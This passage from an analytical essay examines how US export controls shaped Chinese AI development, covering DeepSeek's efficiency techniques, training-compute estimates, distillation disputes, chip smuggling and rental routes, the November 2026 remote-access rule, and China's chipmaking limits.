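The method saves arithmetic but needs more memory and communication. The chips have to store all 671 billion parameters, and because the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to its experts and back. This was a problem for DeepSeek because Nvidia had cut the H800's links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek found that V3 needed about as much time for communication as for computation, so doing one after the other would have taken roughly twice as long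 as doing both at once.

The engineers gave each server eight fast network cards, one per chip, for traffic between servers. That network was still about four times slower than the links inside a server, so they restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. Each server received a token's data once and passed it on over its faster internal links. DeepSeek also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. Nearly all the communication then took place during computation, but up to 20 of the small processors inside each H800 had to move data during training instead of doing arithmetic.

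DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one very large value would not reduce the precision of thousands of others. It also moved partial sums into a more precise format after every 128 multiplications, because the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

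V3 also saves memory, mainly when people use the finished model. To write the next word, a model refers back to stored numbers for every earlier token. V3 compresses these to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 7 of an H800 chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, instead of 52.

The mixture of experts and the 8-bit arithmetic would have saved computing power on any suitable chip. The limit of four servers per token and much of the scheduling work made up for slow links. These are closer to what economists call substitution, because DeepSeek used engineers' time in place of a chip feature it could not buy.

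### The size of the training run

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition when the model reads the token, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameter. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's reported chip time fits this. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Each H800 would have done about 340 trillion useful operations a second, around 35 per cent of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. Outsiders can check the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens.

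Training Llama 405B on the same amount of text as V3 would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the same formula, eleven times what V3 needed. At the speed DeepSeek's 2,048 chips reached with V3, that run would have lasted nearly 600 days. DeepSeek had cut R, the amount of the denied input required in the formula for delay, by a factor of about eleven compared with a dense model of Llama's size.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish how much compute they used to train the models DeepSeek chose for comparison, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, and Anthropic paid as much per operation as DeepSeek, the model took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about five times as much as V3. The true ratio could easily be half or double that.

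### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours across all stages of training and an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek notes in its technical report that this excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early version of R1, DeepSeek's next model, and the cost table has no entry for training that version.

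Many people nevertheless compared the figure with the whole budgets of American companies. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. Amodei's figure for Claude, like DeepSeek's for V3, covers the training of one model. If "a few" means two to five, Claude cost about four to nine times as much as V3.

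The rest of DeepSeek's spending is uncertain. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, thought they had about 10,000 A100s and 50,000 chips of the newer generation that includes the H100 and H800. If so, V3's final run used about 3 per cent of their chips for two months, leaving the others available for experiments or serving customers.

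### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced a similar model, o1, in September 2024, but kept most of the method secret. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's method in detail.

DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and rewarding what works. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final result of each one, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running the model's code. The training then made the better answers more likely, according to a score for each:

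score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Comparing answers within a group saves computing power because it doesn't require training a second large model to judge the first, as the older standard method does.

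R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also became much longer, without instructions to write more, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1's answers readable, DeepSeek also trained it on some well-written examples.

DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025 that this stage had cost only $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At $2 an hour per chip, that is 147,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth of what V3 took. But a model that writes thousands of words before answering needs more computing power to answer each question, so R1 added to the demand for chips once people began to use it.

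By 27 January 2025 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent in one day, which took more than $600 billion off the company's value. Investors seem to have worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few. The shares had mostly recovered by the time CSIS published its analysis a few weeks later.

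### Had the controls failed?

Many commentators in both countries concluded that the controls had failed. They argued that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become efficient, and that its success proved a company could build a leading model without huge numbers of the best American chips.

V3's design supports part of this, because a company with fast links would have had little reason to limit each token to four servers. Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, also write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints."

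Amodei replied within days of R1's release with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which argues that V3's cost was close to what anyone following the field should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four a year. He also thought V3 was enough worse than the best American models of a year earlier to halve its expected cost again. A model on trend would therefore cost an eighth as much as those models. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few $10M's".

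The result depends on two of Amodei's own guesses. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, a figure CSIS cites. At that rate, the expected saving is a factor of six instead of eight, and the comparable American model would have cost about $33 million, which still fits. At the slower rate of 1.68 a year, from a 2020 paper by Amodei's own team, it would have cost only about $19 million, and V3 begins to look unusually cheap. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had campaigned for stricter controls, but he knew what Claude had cost, which outside commentators did not.

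Second, he argued that DeepSeek was not very short of chips. He found SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 newer chips plausible and guessed that large American companies had only two or three times as many. Some of DeepSeek's chips were H800s that it had probably bought before the ban, others were slower H20s that were still legal, and some had probably been smuggled. He concluded that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency.

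That is hard to reconcile with the sentence by Zhao and colleagues, though both could be right if DeepSeek had many chips but could not put enough of one kind in one place. Another explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency has little to do with export controls. High-Flyer traded shares at high speed, and CSIS points out that such firms are obsessed with getting more out of their computers because a few billionths of a second can decide whether a trade makes money. The scarcity of chips probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but they would likely have looked for ways to use less computing power anyway.

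Amodei's third argument is that when everyone adopts the savings, the company with more chips keeps its advantage. If a new method halves the computing a model needs, a company with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 4,000, and a company with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000. The second company still has 50 times as much computing power. Amodei expected American companies to use the savings to train better models, not to buy fewer chips. DeepSeek made this easier by publishing its methods and some of its code, and CSIS reports that Western researchers had already reproduced some of the results.

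The two sides were partly arguing about different aims. The controls were a poor way to stop China from training a model as good as GPT-4o, because doing so took less computing power every year. But Sullivan's stated aim was the largest possible lead, and efficiency gains that both countries share don't reduce the ratio between their resources. The claim that advanced chips no longer mattered was the weakest part of the first reading, since DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips as fast as the H100 at arithmetic.

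### Distillation

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model to improve much smaller models, which then reasoned better than ordinary versions of the same size. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

A student model that copies a good teacher model can skip the trial and error that R1-Zero went through. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in all, many of them wrong, and generating answers takes up most of the computing in this kind of training. The student gets worked solutions from the start, and its developer also learns which kinds of problem are worth including.

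By January 2025 there were reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, though Amodei declined to take a position on them in his essay. By April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. The White House made the same accusation on 23 April, and DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, the next day.

The most specific public evidence is a count of accounts and messages. Michael Horowitz, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts and exchanging over 16 million messages with Claude. Those totals seem to come from an Anthropic statement about three Chinese companies combined, so DeepSeek's own share was probably much smaller. The count is good evidence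 that somebody was systematically collecting Claude's answers, but it can't show how much of the text the companies used in training or how much it improved their models.

In documents released with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1's success had depended on its rivals' outputs. V3's training text could still have included answers from American models that other people had posted online, and the denial doesn't cover V4.

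Chris McGuire, another of the Council's fellows, thinks distillation saves DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars" in research costs. He gives no calculation, and the upper end is more than SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent on servers by early 2025. For R1, the possible saving on the final training was tiny, because the whole reasoning stage cost $294,000. The possible saving has probably grown since. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were quickly raising their spending on this stage towards hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that distills another's model could avoid part of that.

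Distillation can't replace the first and largest stage of training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used for V4. A company therefore still needs enough chips to train a strong base model, much as the Soviet project still needed uranium despite its spies. It also can't distill a model until that model is available to the public, so distillation can help it catch up faster but is a poor way to get ahead.

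### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, that use even smaller fractions of their parameters than V3 did. The table compares them with two other Chinese models of 2026, Kimi K3 from Moonshot and LongCat 2.0 from the delivery company Meituan. The figures for Kimi K3 and LongCat 2.0 come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026). The last column uses the same formula as for V3.

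| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | About 48 billion | 3.0% | Over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
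| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Unknown, assumed 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 405B, for comparison | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% | Assumed 14.8 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's own estimate of K3's training compute is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. By either figure, Moonshot used about seven times as much compute for K3 as DeepSeek had used for V3. Chinese developers were getting more from each operation, but the larger ones were also using more operations, as Amodei had expected all developers to do.

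V4's main improvement is that it handles long texts more efficiently. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Some of V4's layers merge groups of earlier tokens into single entries and compare the new token with only the most relevant entries, while others merge much larger groups and compare it with every entry. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computing per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for earlier tokens.

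DeepSeek also stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory but doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic on existing chips. Muon, a newer method for adjusting the parameters, lets the model learn faster. LongCat has a block of 135 billion parameters that stores common combinations of tokens, so it can look some things up instead of calculating them.

DeepSeek went further in working around slow links with V4. It divided the experts into small groups, so that a chip can start computing for one group while data for the next is still arriving. It calculated that each gigabyte per second of link speed then supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip as fast as Huawei's 910C, which does about 750 trillion, would need around 122 gigabytes per second in each direction, and faster links would add little. The American rule of 2022 set its limit at 600 for both directions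 combined, so a chip could stay well under it and still run this part of the model at full speed. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

Even with these savings, DeepSeek did not have enough chips to serve its customers. McGuire reports that when DeepSeek released the V4 preview, it acknowledged that it lacked the computing power to offer the Pro version to most customers.

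## 2023 to 2026: how Nvidia chips kept reaching Chinese developers

DeepSeek's engineers cut the computing power that a good model needs, but they still trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Most other Chinese developers relied on Nvidia too. By early 2025 they had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

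The American rules of October 2023 ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Chinese developers could still buy the weaker chips that the American government allowed, rent chips in other countries, or buy smuggled chips, and only the smuggling clearly broke American law.

### Smuggling in 2024

CNAS estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers had news reports of individual deals but no count of the whole trade, so they simulated it many times, drawing each unknown number at random from a plausible range. They modelled two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies bought small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, placed large orders with chip or server makers, and sent part of each order to China.

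The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered this evidence patchy and probably unreliable.

The median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. That range is so wide that smuggling could have hardly mattered or could have undone much of the embargo.

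In one reported deal, a broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer. That was more than the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, while GZERO Media puts the value of the servers sent there at $510 million.

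Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that Super Micro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. Prosecutors value the servers that arrived in April and May 2025 at $510 million, but give no explicit value for other months. They also allege that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers, and that most of them went to China. If "most" means at least half, the total would be between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, the range Epoch AI uses.

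The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to fool American inspectors and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less direct. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's staff found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though some could have been in storage or at places Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI considers it possible that none were smuggled.

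Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, which it can do without a trial. The Justice Department was still investigating in early December.

The table summarises the cases in Epoch AI's list. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents | Legal position in early December 2026 |
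|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | Three people charged |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Under investigation and blacklisted |
| Ten smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 | Varied, with one quantity from a plea deal |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the computing power in these allegations. The plea deal involved 1,776 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the total. Other countries have brought cases too. In August 2026, for example, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million.

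### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Its researchers reached this figure in two ways and averaged the results. First, they took the alleged cases, reduced them to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled them up to account for undiscovered smuggling. The scaling affects the result most. For example, if 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the table really reached China, and police and reporters had discovered 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. If they had discovered only 10 per cent, it would be 1.5 million. The researchers thought 25 per cent most likely, partly by comparison with tax evasion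 and corporate fraud.

Second, they estimated how many sellers were active inside China and how many chips each one sold. For instance, 75 sellers averaging 2,000 chips each in 2024 would have sold 150,000. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise openly and reporters can find them. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, compared with 530,000 from the alleged cases.

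An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. That is well within Epoch AI's range, but the agreement proves little because the analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Customs records provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China did not ban the servers, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but exporters had good reason to disguise them in Malaysia. At the Super Micro prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with smuggling, since two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent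 reasons, but smugglers also used other routes, which this gap would not capture.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use an Nvidia chip without importing it. It sends its data and software over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, which runs the job and sends back the results. Until November 2026 the American rules mostly controlled where a chip went and who bought it. Since 2023 a Chinese company had needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre anywhere in the world, but a Singaporean company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

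An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* said chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". In summer 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

President Biden's administration had tried to gain more control over such data centres. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. That May, days before the rule was due to take effect, President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce it. The government did not replace the rule for 18 months, and data centres in Southeast Asia expanded in the meantime.

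Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents owned by the main American cloud companies and allows for what American AI developers rent. About 20 million have been sold worldwide since 2022, so the top of the range is nearly half the total and is better read as an upper limit than a likely figure.

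A rough comparison suggests a figure near the bottom. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that about 2.7 million H100-equivalents are available to China, including through Western cloud services. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.9 million inside China, including smuggled chips. The difference is about 800,000, but this could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand because the two counts use different methods and may cover different dates.

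### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rules. It is far slower than an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it better at running finished models than at training them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, with the combined computing power of only about 220,000 H100s.

Chinese buyers of the H20 therefore paid about $82,000 for each H100-equivalent of computing. The Super Micro servers cost about $18,000 for the same amount at the maker's price, so a smuggler could double that and still charge less than half the H20's price for the same computing. The H20's fast memory gave it extra value for companies running models, but companies that wanted to train them had a strong reason to buy on the black market.

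In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. Smuggling apparently increased. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China over the next three months, and Nvidia's B200, which is much faster than the H20, was the most sought after. Some of these chips may have been in the servers from the Super Micro case, which is one reason Epoch AI did not add sellers' reported volumes to the alleged diversions.

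The American government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume. Unlike the Soviet Union, which took all the uranium it could find in 1945, China was willing to give up some legal American chips, presumably because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones.

### Approved and delivered H200s

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the American government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but the think tank IFP found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still mainly used chips of its generation at the time. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case, instead of presuming against them.

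Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. They show requests to sell China 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its American competitor AMD.

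An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the approved chips would have provided at least 879,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

Very few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists several of the largest approved orders, including 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and notes that the records still marked them "not shipped". Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

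The two sets of figures are consistent, because a licence permits a sale but does not require it. It is less clear from the published accounts why so few sales went through. Nvidia said the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and the fee made the chips more expensive. Beijing may also have discouraged purchases, as it had with the H20. Some customers probably sought approval for more chips than they meant to buy. Tencent had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and another 75,000 from AMD, and might have chosen between them.

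Critics objected to the approvals whether or not the chips arrived. Chris McGuire pointed out that more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. If those sales had gone ahead, the American government would have let chips reach the kind of customer its 2022 rules aimed to deny.

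### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a Chinese-owned company with a total processing score above 12 million. This is the same score that the bureau has used since 2022, added up over all the chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

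12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Data centres that share work count as one under the rule. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was 2.7 times the limit. With 760 chips, the same training run would have taken about 146 days instead of 54, so a company willing to wait could still train a model like V3 on rented chips without triggering the rule. Kimi K3 needed nearly seven times as much computing as V3, so at the same speed its training would have taken more than two and a half years.

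The rule also applies to chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

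To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says American-owned companies there are excluded as long as exporters report the shipments.

The rule still has some gaps. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres. That would be little use for training one large model but would work well for serving customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. And it still regulates the hardware, not the rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license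 remote access directly, as Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains.

### Huang's testimony and the Chip Security Act

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China and that Nvidia's largest systems were too heavy to smuggle. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive became public, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

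The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had complied with the law and never knowingly diverted chips. He also said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia's general counsel had testified in private the day before. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers said afterwards that the counsel had contradicted Huang and left them doubting how carefully Nvidia had followed the rules.

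Huang's admission is credible because it went against his earlier position and his company's interest, but it does little to narrow the estimates. The hearing also mixed illegal and legal supply. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about both smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Most of that remote use had been legal until two weeks before the hearing.

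The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to show whether they have gone to a forbidden country. One option is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the computer were in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen would be too far away to pass as one in Singapore.

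The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software.

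The version a House committee approved in March would also let the Commerce Department rely on periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company with advance notice could move chips before inspectors arrived. The dummy servers described in the Super Micro allegations suggest that smugglers would make that kind of effort.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include the bill in the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed the act, though it has passed one every year for decades. The March version of the bill gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, so chips might leave the United States without it until late 2027.

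### How much of the supply the United States permitted

| Route | H100-equivalents | Under American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Illegal |
| Renting abroad | At least 670,000, true figure unknown | Generally legal until November 2026 |
| H20 sales, 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 | Legal |
| H200 and AMD sales, from December 2025 | At least 879,000 approved, very few delivered | Legal with a licence |

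Rented chips and H20s together come to at least 890,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 660,000 smuggled. More than half of the Nvidia computing power was probably legal, although the range for smuggling is wide enough that the illegal supply could have been larger. The table leaves out the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought earlier. Including them would increase the legal share.

Even the smuggling succeeded partly because the United States chose to spend little on enforcement. In 2025 CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. More inspectors would not have stopped every shipment, but officials had done little to find out how many they could stop.

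This supply made China's delay harder to estimate than the Soviet Union's had been in the 1940s. The United States knowingly let the Soviet Union have only a few hundred kilograms of uranium and its compounds, so Groves and the CIA mainly had to judge what the Soviets could find for themselves. An analyst in October 2022 also had to predict American policy, which changed direction several times over the next four years.

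## 2020 to 2026: making AI chips in China

TSMC made Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910, until it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. SMIC was the best replacement in China, but it had no EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will still produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is also much weaker, so together they provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Huawei also needed parts from Taiwan and South Korea to make many of its Ascends.

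### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Engineers can lower k by refining the process, but not below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35. With a k of 0.28, the half-pitch is about 40 nanometres, so the lines are about 80 nanometres apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 30 nanometres apart in one exposure.

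The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip are about 40 nanometres apart. A factory with DUV machines can print every second wire, then fill the gaps with another exposure. It can also coat both sides of each printed line and remove the line, which leaves two narrower ones. Doing this twice leaves four. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, says it has reached a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres by dividing the pattern in four, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. A 5-nanometre-class processor needs similar treatment for its finest layers.

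Each extra pass takes machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The passes also have to line up within a few nanometres. If each pass ruined 1 per cent of the chips, 30 extra passes would leave 74 per cent working.

Large chips suffer most from flaws. If defects fall at random, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

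where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. By the formula, their yields would be 18 and 35 per cent, and a wafer would give more than three times as many good dies of the smaller size. SMIC's true yields are secret, and chipmakers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.

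SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade.

Chinese engineers are trying to build their own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030.

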